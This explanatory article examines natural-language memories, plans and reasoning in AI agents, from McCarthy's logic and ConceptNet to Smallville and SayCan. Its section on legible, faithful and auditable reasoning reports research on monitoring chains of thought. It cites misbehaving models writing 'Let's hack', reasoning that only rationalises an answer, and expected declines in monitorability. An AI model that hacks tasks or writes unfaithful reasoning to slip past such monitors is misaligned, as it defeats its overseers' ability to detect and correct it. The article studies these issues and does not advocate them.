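# Natural language as the internal representation of autonomous agents: ambiguity and interpretability

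## What does it mean for an agent to reason in natural language?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal, without a person steering each step. Examples include a robot that tidies a kitchen and a program that books a trip through websites. Both need an internal stand-in for the world, because the cup the robot must fetch may be in another room and the trip has not happened yet. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) called such a stand-in a surrogate in *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*

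An agent's internal representation is the form in which it stores and processes its goals, beliefs, plans and reasoning steps. A formal representation uses a notation with fixed syntax and exact meaning, such as logic or a planning language. A latent representation is made of lists of numbers inside a neural network, which people cannot read directly. A natural-language representation is made of sentences in a human language such as English. Sentences became a practical choice with large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. When designers build an agent around such a model, text becomes its "*de facto* internal representation", as Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) put it in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Here, a language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, memories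 and plans as text.

Researchers described agents as having "beliefs" before language models existed, and the term does not imply consciousness. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) sets out the standard scheme. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms describe roles, which any of the three forms of representation can fill. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains that a belief in AgentSpeak, an agent programming language from 1996, is a logical predicate. In a language agent, the same belief is a line of English in a file.

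### Interface and medium

Many machines use English only as an interface and do not reason in it. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) sketches a robot chef that works this way. When a person tells it to make dinner, a language model translates the request into symbols. An agent built in Soar, a long-established system for agents that use symbols and rules, then plans and acts on those symbols. The language model translates the agent's replies back into English.

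Such a machine can also use numbers internally instead of symbols. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and an English instruction into robot movements, and it represents everything in between as numbers. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places robots on a spectrum from formal symbols to lists of numbers and finds that most systems mix the two.

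An agent reasons in natural language when it stores the sentences themselves and its later steps depend on them. The inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, are a clear case, described in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). Each inhabitant has a backstory and a growing file of observations, both written in English. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed that goal and a summary of recent events to a language model, which wrote a plan for the day. The agent then went around town inviting the other residents and asking what activities they would like.

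A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine deleting the English once the agent has received it. The robot chef could carry on using its symbols, but the party planner would lose the information it needs to plan the party.

### What the sentences are for

Sentences can do several jobs inside one agent. For a household robot they might look like this:

| Job | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals and rules | "Keep the kitchen tidy. Stay out of the nursery while the baby is asleep." |
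| Memory | "There was no dishwasher in this kitchen when I looked yesterday." |
| Description of the present state | "The red cup is on the table near the door." |
| Plan | "Fetch the cup, wash it, put it on the shelf." |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "The sink is full of plates, so the cup has to wait until I have emptied it." |
| Messages between modules | From the camera software to the planner: "A person has just come in." |

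Few agents use words for all of these jobs. Sumers and colleagues compare several agents, including SayCan and Voyager. SayCan, an early robot system, takes English commands and uses a language model to help choose among a fixed set of skills, but the skills are neural networks and it has no long-term memory. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, stores the skills it learns as program code. Even an agent that writes down everything it observes keeps much of its know-how in the language model's weights and in the code around the model. Whether an agent "reasons in natural language" therefore has to be judged separately for each job.

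### One belief in three forms

Suppose the household robot has seen a cup. Its belief might take any of these forms:

- **Natural language:** The red cup is on the table near the door.
- **Formal:** `Red(cup3) ∧ On(cup3, table1) ∧ Near(table1, door2)`, where `∧` means "and".
- **Latent:** `[0.21, −1.37, 0.08, 0.94, …]`, with invented numbers; a real list might run to thousands of entries.

The English sentence gives a colour, a kind of object and a rough place, and anyone who reads English can check it by looking into the room. It leaves open which cup is meant if the house has two red ones, and whether the cup or the table is near the door. A long table may reach the door while the cup stands at the far end. Lindes and Skiker list seven ways in which people pick out objects in a kitchen, among them "the third drawer down" and "the knife", meaning the knife from a previous step. That last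 kind is awkward for an agent that stores English, because the conversation that made "the knife" clear may be gone when the robot rereads the phrase a day later.

The formula removes those doubts. `cup3` is one particular cup, however many others the house contains, and the brackets show that the table is the thing near the door. A program can also check mechanically what follows from the formula. An AgentSpeak agent uses a plan only when the plan's stated conditions follow logically from the agent's current beliefs. But somebody has to decide what `Near` means, perhaps "less than two metres away", and supply the software that connects `cup3` with the object on the table. The formula does not provide this connection between a symbol and a thing in the world, which is called grounding. The robot can have no beliefs about a crack in the cup unless a designer included a predicate for cracks.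 Cohen and colleagues count this as the main drawback of formal notation, because the system can represent only some of the things a person may say.

The list of numbers can record the exact shade of red, the tilt of the cup and a degree of doubt about both, without anyone having named these properties in advance. The network can compute an arm movement directly from it. A person learns nothing from looking at the list, because no single entry need stand for "red", and the same list would represent something else, or nothing, in a different network. Cohen and colleagues judge that systems of this type can generalise better than formal ones given enough data. However, these systems need more data and computing power to train, and their behaviour is harder to explain or guarantee.

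### How a language model feeds on its own text

A language agent still relies partly on numbers, because the language model at its centre is a neural network. Its sentences are more than labels because of the way the model produces text.

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are reasonable continuations. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. In symbols, each step draws from

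$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i}),$$

where $w_i$ is the next token and $w_{<i}$ is everything before it. The text before it includes the user's question and also whatever the model has written so far. The calculation is the same for both.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself on the way to an answer or action. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka gives the example of a model asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes that 5 and 5 add up to 10 but their product is 25, then tries 3 and 7, which work. When it makes the second attempt, its input includes the text of the first, which changes the probabilities of what comes next. If someone altered the line about 25 before the model continued, the model would compute its next token from the altered line.

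Writing out the reasoning is close to indispensable for hard problems because of how the network is designed. To produce one token, a standard model passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each computing on the results of the one below. When it processes later tokens, the model can use numbers it computed for earlier ones, but only in layers higher than those that produced them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) show in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the only way to bring a result from a high layer back to a low one for further work is to write a token and read it in again. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text at some point. They compare the chain of thought to working memory, where a person holds intermediate results while thinking.

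How much a model can compute before it must write something down depends on how it is built. In September 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra uses "recurrent depth", which means passing its internal values through the same layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it very likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's computation is within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

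The same feedback also works over longer periods. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent can remember the morning's events in the afternoon only if a program saves them and puts them back into the model's input. This is how a sentence about a party could shape a whole day of visits in Smallville. A written belief or reasoning step can therefore influence what a language agent does next, unlike an ordinary log file, which only records what a program has already done. The mechanism doesn't guarantee that every written sentence affects the agent's behavior, or that everything affecting its behavior is written down.

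### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In everyday speech "ambiguous" covers almost any loose instruction. It helps to separate three faults, because they call for different repairs.

An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Bring me my glasses" may refer to spectacles or to tumblers, and the robot has to choose one. An expression is vague when it has one meaning with no sharp boundary. A table one metre from the door is near it and a table ten metres away is not, but there is no exact distance at which "near" stops being true, so a robot that needs a yes or no has to choose a cutoff. An expression is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent must decide in order to act. Lindes and Skiker give the example of "cook". Cooking a potato, scrambled eggs or dinner requires very different procedures, and the verb doesn't specify any of them, so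 the robot has to find the missing information elsewhere.

Formal notation removes some of these faults better than others. A well-formed formula has only one reading, so it is unambiguous, though someone must first choose the right formula. A designer can remove vagueness by giving `Near` a cut-off, but the cut-off may not match what the speaker had in mind. Underspecification can remain, since a goal such as `On(cup3, shelf1)` states the result exactly but doesn't specify how to carry the cup there without spilling.

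### Legible, faithful, auditable

Reasoning is legible when a person can easily follow it as written. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the agent's answer or action. Suppose a robot writes, "I took the long way round because the hall floor was wet." This explanation is legible, but it is not faithful if the robot would have taken the same route with a dry floor.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built this gap into their definitions. They grade legibility from 0 to 4, and a chain of thought can score 4 even if its reasoning is confused or gives the reader no information about the final answer. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. To check the scoring, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Removing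 paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high, because the remaining text still read well. Neither score measures faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues say nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. They also warn that on an easy task the text may be a rationalisation with no connection to how the model got its answer.

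Auditability is how well an outsider can establish, from the records an agent keeps, what it did and why. Legible records help, but an auditor who wants to know why the agent acted also needs them to be faithful, at least on the point at issue. Monitorability is more modest. It is how well an observer can predict or detect features of an agent's behaviour from its written reasoning, and it does not require a complete record. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models often write something like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, and one such line may be enough to raise an alarm. Monitorability may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent.

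### Four claims to test

The arguments for and against natural language as an agent's internal representation come down to four claims.

1. **It makes agents easier to program.** Anyone who can write a sentence can add a goal or correct a memory. This can hold even if the agent's written reasoning is unfaithful, as long as the agent does what the sentence asks.
2. **It makes agents easier to audit.** *Theoretical Foundations for Semantic Cognition in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes that agents store beliefs as natural-language expressions, lists interpretability among the advantages. Whether auditors benefit depends on how much of what drives the agent gets into the text.
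3. **It makes agents better able to explain themselves.** The reasons are already in words, so the agent can simply report them. That is worth little if the words are not the reasons.
4. **It costs precision.** A sentence leaves open things that a formula settles. How much that matters depends on how well the language model fills the gaps from context, and on what a wrong guess would cost.

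## Why did researchers disagree about natural language as a language for thought?

The worry about precision is much older than language agents. From the late 1950s, most researchers who wanted a machine to use everyday knowledge wrote that knowledge in logic, while a minority thought English would serve better. Philosophers and psychologists had a similar dispute about whether people think in the language they speak or in a more exact inner code. Both disputes are largely about ambiguity.

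### Common sense written in logic

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the logical approach in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper for a symposium at Teddington, England, in November 1958. He described a program called the advice taker, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and act on what it could deduce from them. In his main example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts such as `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)` and `at(car, home)`, and with general rules such as

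$$\text{at}(x,y) \wedge \text{at}(y,z) \rightarrow \text{at}(x,z).$$

This rule and the first two facts yield `at(I, home)`. The car is at home too, and another rule allows walking between things in the same walkable place, so the program can conclude that walking to the car is possible. A similar rule for driving covers the rest of the trip.

The program applies a rule by matching patterns of symbols, so it needs no concept of a desk. If the facts and rules are true, so is everything it deduces from them. People can also change its behaviour without rewriting it. If someone replaces `at(car, home)` with `at(car, garage)`, the same rules lead to a different plan. McCarthy wanted an agent that people could instruct by telling it things. Advocates of English want this too, but disagree with him about the notation.

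His notation kept some of the looseness of English. The symbol `at` relates a person to a desk and a house to a county, and the rule treats both as the same relation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott later warned that familiar names like this can mislead the people who write the formulas.

The largest attempt to carry out McCarthy's programme was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff, many of them trained in logic or philosophy, wrote everyday facts by hand in CycL, a language derived from predicate logic. In CycL, `(genls Tree-ThePlant Plant)` means that every tree is a plant. The English word "tree" can mean an oak or a family tree, so the staff gave the plant its own symbol, and the inference program never has to choose between the meanings. But to use Cyc on ordinary text, a program must first translate the text into CycL, which requires resolving the ambiguities that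 CycL excludes.

### Common sense written in English

Hugo Liu and Push Singh (2004), of the MIT Media Lab, argued for English in *Commonsense Reasoning in and over Natural Language*. Their system, ConceptNet, drew on a website where over 14,000 members of the public had entered nearly 700,000 English sentences stating facts that everybody knows. A program matched the sentences against patterns and turned them into a network. Its nodes were short English fragments such as "buy food", connected by 19 kinds of labelled link, including `IsA`, `PartOf`, `UsedFor` and `EffectOf`.

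ConceptNet was therefore a hybrid, with English phrases as nodes and a small formal vocabulary for the links between them. It reasoned mainly by following these links. Starting from "buy food", it could reach "fall asleep" by way of having food, eating it, feeling full and feeling sleepy. The chain describes a plausible course of events, but no step is a deduction, since many people eat and stay awake. Liu and Singh thought this kind of inference was more useful than proof for a program dealing with everyday text.

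They argued in part that a new symbol in a logical system means nothing until somebody writes axioms connecting it to other symbols, whereas an English word already has a meaning because people use it. A contributor can type "food" without defining it, and a stranger can tell whether the entry is right. This is why 14,000 untrained people could do work for which Cyc needed specialists.

Supporters of natural language also defended its ambiguity. In logic, whoever writes a fact must decide at the outset exactly what it covers. "Buy food" doesn't specify which food, from whom or for which meal, so it can apply both to a trip to the market and to buying a sandwich at a station. A program that can judge two phrases roughly similar can apply what it knows about buying food to "purchase groceries", even though nobody has stated that the two are the same.

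Liu and Singh acknowledged the drawbacks of using English. It has no complete formal semantics (a set of rules that determines what each sentence means and what follows from it), so nobody can prove that a ConceptNet inference is sound. People can also phrase the same fact in many ways, so a program may store it several times without detecting the duplicates, or fail to find it because the question uses other words. Words are also imprecise. "Red" refers to different colours in "red apple", "red wine" and "red hair", and a program that treats it as a single property will draw false conclusions about at least one of them.

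"Wine" inherits its meaning from use only for a reader who knows how people use the word. ConceptNet's contributors knew this, but in the program the word was a string of letters with some links attached, much like a symbol in Cyc but less carefully defined. English made ConceptNet's knowledge easy to collect and check, but in 2004 it did much less to help the program reason with that knowledge.

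### English outside, a formal language inside

Stuart Shapiro, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, took a position between these two. He spent decades on SNePS, a logic that he designed to fit the way English works. For example, its connective `andor` can express the English "either ... or" with more than two options. When English speakers say that a cup is either in the sink, on the shelf or in the cupboard, they mean that it is in exactly one of these places. Chaining the standard "exclusive or" of logic across the three statements does not express this, because the chain is also true when all three statements are true. With `andor`, an author specifies the minimum and maximum number of propositions in a set that are true, so "exactly one of these three" becomes a single simple formula.

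Shapiro (2006), in *Natural Language Competent Robots*, applied the same thinking to robots. He wanted people to command robots in English and also to program them in English, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had called foolish. He reasoned that a robot that understands sequences, conditions and repetition in English, as well as sentences of the form "The way to do X is to do Y", has all the constructs of a procedural programming language. But instead of proposing that the robot think in English, he said its language-understanding system must translate each sentence into an internal acting language, in which the robot can execute the representation of a verb phrase.

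He then used that one structure for several jobs. The robot obeys a command by executing the structure that represents its understanding of it. When it has finished, it adds representations of itself and the time to the structure, which forms a belief that it performed the action. A language generator turns this belief into an English report. The report matches what the robot executed because both come from the same structure, whereas a language agent's account of itself is not automatically connected to what it did in this way. The drawback is that everything depends on the translation, and Shapiro admitted in 2006 that computers did not fully understand natural language.

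### The ambiguity argument

There is a similar dispute about human thought. In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols that combine according to rules, as words do in a sentence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a formal language, comparable to a computer's machine language, rather than a natural language such as Spanish. One of Fodor's reasons was that a child learning what "dog" means has to guess at the meaning, and needs some medium for the guess before having the word.

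The argument from ambiguity, which Fodor also used, became widely known through *The Language Instinct* (1994) by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker collected newspaper headlines with unfortunate second readings, such as one recommending a child's stool for use in the garden. Whoever wrote that headline had furniture in mind. Reconstructed, the argument runs:

1. The sentence has two meanings.
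2. The writer's thought had only one of them.
3. If the thought had consisted of the English sentence and nothing more, nothing would have made it a thought about furniture.
4. So the thought did not consist of the English sentence.

A sentence can be ambiguous even when each word is clear. "Everybody loves somebody" may mean that each person loves someone, or that there is one person whom everybody loves. Single words can also be ambiguous. In *Relations between language and thought*, Gleitman and Papafragou (2013) give the examples "bat", "bank" and "bug", each of which goes with several concepts that are plainly distinct in thought.

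Pinker added problems that have little to do with double meanings. In an example borrowed from McDermott, Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. A machine that works on the English alone can deduce that Ralph lives in Africa and has tusks. A human reader knows that all the elephants share one Africa while each has its own tusks, but the sentences have the same form and do not mark the difference. Pinker also pointed to words such as "he" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who is speaking and where.

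The third premise is the most open to challenge. *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?* (Dupre, 2020) distinguishes a language as a public system for communicating from a language as a mechanism in one speaker's mind. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky study the mental mechanism. On their view, "Everybody loves somebody" is one string of sounds that can come from two different mental structures, each with one meaning. The ambiguity arises only when the speaker turns a structure into sound. A person could then think in natural language, in the sense of a mental mechanism, without having ambiguous thoughts. Dupre defends this idea with qualifications but also raises a difficulty. People easily understand "The child seems sleeping", which breaks the rules of English grammar. If the grammar cannot produce the sentence, the thought it conveys seems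 to need some other medium.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a more everyday version of the view in *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996). He allowed that much thinking happens without words, but argued that some conscious thinking consists of inner speech, the silent sentences that many people notice when they work something out. He relied partly on introspection. Dupre replies that introspection reveals only conscious thought and may be a poor guide to how the mind works. In 2002 Carruthers added that language lets specialised systems in the mind combine their results, for example by joining a fact about colour to a fact about place. He later gave up the claim that inner speech can be a judgement or decision. He now holds that these happen unconsciously, though hearing oneself say something inwardly can still affect what one thinks next.

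### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists can test some of these claims directly. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review two decades of this research in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. A set of areas in the left half of the brain becomes active whenever people understand or produce sentences, whether spoken, written or signed. If people reason in sentences, these areas should also be active during reasoning, and people who lose them should lose the ability to reason.

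The review finds neither. Brain scans show little activity in the language areas while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still do algebra, work out causes and find their way around. Other people can have nearly normal language but serious difficulties in reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues also find no support in brain studies for Carruthers's 2002 proposal.

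*Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested abstract logic, which had received less attention. In one task, people saw how one list of numbers turned into another, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged easier and harder syllogisms. Reading sentences instead of made-up words raised activity in the language areas by about 1.55 on the scanner's percentage scale. Working out a rule raised activity by 0.26 compared with applying one. Harder syllogisms produced no reliable increase over easier ones. Both sets activated the language areas because people had to read them, but the extra logical difficulty drew on other parts of the brain.

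Kean and colleagues also tested two men with aphasia so severe that they could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". One worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, which is in the normal range. Both scored well above average for their age on puzzles with geometric patterns. The sample is small, though such cases are rare. The men could not attempt the syllogisms, which are presented in words, and the pattern puzzles mix deduction with guessing at rules, so only the brain scans provide evidence that pure deduction does not need language.

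Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, challenges the framework behind these studies and objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language", "thought" or "communication". He argues that putting something into words helps to create the thought, and he doubts that the location of brain activity can show what language does. The objection about definitions is fair, because a defender of Chomsky's view and a neuroscientist may mean different things by "language". His doubt about brain activity is a weaker objection to the evidence from aphasia, in which people go on reasoning after losing most of their language.

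*Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a letter in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, disputes an earlier review in which Fedorenko and colleagues treat language as the work of a single separate network. If language is spread across the brain, as the letter argues, inactivity in that network does not prove that language is absent. Fedorenko has published a reply. Other researchers cite experiments in which a verbal task, such as repeating syllables, disrupts a nonverbal one. Kean and colleagues answer that many of these verbal tasks occupy the brain areas for speech sounds instead of those for words and grammar, and that many of the experiments lack an equally difficult nonverbal distraction for comparison.

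On present evidence, adults can do a great deal of reasoning without sentences, which counts against the view that all thought is inner speech. But this does not establish Fodor's alternative, an inner code. *Pinker on the Thinker*, a reply to Pinker, notes that people without language who repair broken locks may be using mental pictures instead of an inner code. Kean and colleagues accept that words, digits and diagrams may still help people by letting them offload intermediate results, much as a chain of thought does for a language model.

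### A machine that rereads its own notes

Whether the ambiguity argument applies to a machine depends on what the machine keeps besides the sentence. Suppose a household robot has been talking with Maria about her reading glasses and writes, "The glasses are on the shelf. She needs them tomorrow." While the robot's language model is still processing that conversation, the ambiguity does little harm. The model's internal numbers for "glasses" still reflect the earlier talk of reading, so it has more information than the sentence alone, and the argument's third premise is false in this case.

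The next morning, a program puts the two sentences into a fresh input without the conversation. The numbers from the day before are gone, and nothing in the note shows whether "glasses" means spectacles or tumblers, who "she" is, or which day "tomorrow" was. Dupre's distinction does not resolve the ambiguity here. A person who thinks in natural language might have an unambiguous mental structure behind the ambiguous string, but the robot saved only the string. The argument from ambiguity therefore holds for a machine's stored notes, though it may well fail for people.

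The argument from ambiguity proves less than Fodor and Pinker wanted, because a machine can still reason with English. But a saved sentence may record only part of a belief, with the rest in context that the program discarded. Fedorenko and colleagues help explain why this happens so easily. They argue, against Chomsky, that ambiguity is to be expected in a tool for communication, because it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. They say that an artificial language designed to eliminate ambiguity was so complicated that people could not learn it. Leaving things out works only when the listener shares the context, and an agent reading an earlier note may share very little of it.

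Ambiguous notes are more dangerous when the agent combines them. Suppose a robot has one note that reads "The glasses are in the dishwasher", about tumblers, and another that reads "Maria's glasses are wherever the glasses are", written when she had left her spectacles beside another pair. Both were true when the robot wrote them, but if it combines them, it will look for her spectacles in the dishwasher. The inference looks valid because the word "glasses" is the same in both notes, even though its meaning has changed. McCarthy's guarantee that true premises lead to true conclusions holds only if each symbol keeps the same meaning throughout. Kean and colleagues suggest that this kind of unreliability may be one reason why human logic does not rely on the language system.

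A better note would read "Maria's reading glasses are on the hall shelf; she needs them on Tuesday 4 March." This is still English, and writing it requires no training in logic. It removes the ambiguities the writer foresaw, but the writer has to guess what a later reader will not know.

### What language models changed

ConceptNet could store "buy food" but could do little with a sentence that did not fit its 19 relations. It would have lost most of the content of a note such as "The shop on the corner shuts early on Sundays, except in December". Cyc could represent the exception, but only after somebody had translated it into logic. A language model needs no such translation and no list of permitted relations. Given that note, "Today is Sunday 7 December" and a shopping list, it can write that there is no need to hurry.

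Language models also addressed the weak point in Liu and Singh's argument about meaning, which was that only ConceptNet's human readers could use the inherited meaning of its words. A language model can use that meaning too because it learns from an enormous number of examples of people using words, so "red" next to "wine" affects its calculations differently from "red" next to "hair". Kean and colleagues list successes of language models on tests of logic, mathematics and abstract pattern-finding, which would be hard to explain if a system that takes in and produces ordinary text could not reason at all. But a model computes with numbers between one word and the next, so its success does not show that English alone is a sufficient medium for thought.

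It was now practical to draw inferences from free text, which had been the missing part of the case for English. But these inferences lacked McCarthy's guarantee that conclusions follow from their premises, since a likely continuation of some notes may not follow from them.

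## How is an agent built whose memories, plans and reasoning are sentences?

In a language agent, an ordinary program controls when to call the language model, which sentences to put into its input and what to do with the sentences it produces. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, this program also gives each stored sentence its role. "The kitchen is tidy" works as a belief if the program lists it among things the agent has seen, and as a goal if listed among things the agent should bring about.

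The program runs in a loop. It puts each observation into words and stores the result. It then retrieves the stored sentences relevant to the situation, has the model reason about them, carries out the action the model selects, and records what happened.

### The memory of a Smallville resident

Smallville, a simulated town with 25 residents, is still the standard example. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) built the residents around the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The town exists only as a data structure, a tree in which each place contains smaller places and objects, so the residents need no cameras. If "stove" sits under "kitchen" in the tree, the program writes "there is a stove in the kitchen". Residents also receive nearby events as sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each sentence goes into that resident's memory stream, a list that records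 when each entry was created and last retrieved.

The stream soon outgrew the model's input, and irrelevant entries distracted the model even when they fitted. The program therefore gives every memory a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It halves in a little under six days, so memories that are retrieved often keep a high recency score. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program stores the memory. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. For relevance, a language model converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the program measures how closely the two lists point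 in the same direction. The program rescales all three quantities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, since Park and colleagues set every weight $\alpha$ to 1. It then puts the highest-scoring memories into the model's input until the input is full.

Raw observations alone were not enough. Asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, a resident called Klaus named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but hardly knew. Park and colleagues added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and has the model draw conclusions, citing the entries that support them. Each conclusion, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research, goes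 into the stream as a new memory that later reflections can build on. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

The program stores plans in the same stream. Without plans, the model picked whatever seemed sensible at each moment, and Klaus had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The program therefore has the model outline the day in five to eight broad pieces, then divide these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step in the game, it has the model decide whether the resident should react to events or continue with the plan. When a user changed the state of one resident's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made her breakfast again.

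To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the residents and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the full design scored 29.9, the version without reflections 26.9, and the version with no access to the memory stream 21.2. Crowd workers who wrote answers in character scored 23.0. These ratings measure whether an answer suits the character, which is easier to achieve than completing a task.

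An agent can fail to use a memory even when it is stored in plain English. A resident called Tom said he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The file contained two memories about the party, and the program had retrieved only one. The program selects memories by numerical scores, and the relevance score comes from a latent representation.

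### Notes, summaries and plans in current agents

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that work by retrieval still use this scoring. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar loop for simulated guests and hosts at social events. Agents that do long jobs, such as writing software, often use a simpler method, keeping text files that the language model itself writes and edits. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces these files back to Smallville too, because agents first managed their own memory there.

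A coding agent typically works with three kinds of text: notes, a task list and a summary. The notes file, such as CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's coding agent, holds facts and rules that should carry over between sessions, for example "Run the tests before every commit. The payment module is fragile." The program loads this file at the start of a session. The task list holds the plan, and the agent ticks off items as it goes. When the record of the session has almost filled the model's input, the program prompts the model to summarize it, then continues from the summary.

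The risk is that the summary omits something the agent needs later. If it reads "fixed the login bug" and doesn't mention that the fix was temporary, the agent may build on the fix as though it were permanent. A note about "the glasses" loses needed context in the same way once the surrounding conversation is gone, but here the agent discards the context on purpose, many times in a long job. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that compressing a memory well often matters more than accumulating it.

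### One task, step by step

Suppose someone asks a household robot to wash the red cup, and its memory contains these three sentences. The hours, ratings and similarities are invented, but the arithmetic follows Park and colleagues.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to the task | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria said the red cup is hand-painted and must not be scrubbed." | 168 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 |
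| "There is no dishwasher in this kitchen." | 24 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.81 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.81 |
| "I watered the plant on the windowsill." | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |

If there is room for two memories, the robot gets the warning about the paint and the fact about the dishwasher. The rest of the loop might look like this:

| Stage | Text | Where numbers or program calls take over |
|---|---|---|
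| Observe | None yet | The camera delivers a grid of pixel values |
| Describe | "The red cup is on the table. The sink is full of plates." | A neural network turns the pixels into this text |
| Store | The same two sentences | The program adds the time and an importance rating |
| Retrieve | The warning about the paint; the missing dishwasher | The scores 2.00 and 1.81 select them |
| Reason | "I have to wash the cup by hand, with a soft cloth. First I need to empty the sink." | The language model computes a probability for every next token |
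| Choose an action | "Pick up the top plate." | The program calls `pick_up(plate_1)`, and a controller computes the motion of each joint |
| Record | "I moved the top plate to the counter." | A detector rates success at 0.93, and the program treats anything above 0.5 as success |

The next pass through the loop starts with one fewer plate in the sink. The robot uses words in the middle of the loop, but at both ends it has to convert between words and numbers, and either conversion can go wrong. If the first network mistakes a bowl for a cup, the robot may reason flawlessly about the wrong object. If the detector is wrong about the plate, the robot stores a false sentence that looks exactly like a true one.

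Smallville avoids most of this difficulty because its world is already symbolic. To send a resident somewhere, the program has the language model choose from a list of areas, then from the rooms in the chosen area, and so on down to a single spot. An ordinary path-finding algorithm then moves the resident there. A real robot has no such list unless someone provides one.

### Joining words to robot skills

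Google's SayCan system provided one in 2022. A language model that hears "I spilled my drink, can you help?" might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore did not let the model write its own next step. They gave each of the robot's skills a short English label such as "find a sponge", and used the language model to compute how probable each label was as a continuation of the plan. A second network, the value function, looked at the camera image and estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

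$$p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{state}) \times p(\text{label} \mid \text{instruction})$$

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, the value function might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the text of the plan and repeats the calculation until the label with the highest product is "done".

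In a mock kitchen, SayCan's robot chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and successfully carried out 74% of the instructions. Without the value function, it chose a suitable sequence for only 67%. In a real office kitchen, the robot planned almost as well (81%) but completed only 60% of the tasks. SayCan represents the instruction and the plan in words, but the state of the kitchen only as numbers.

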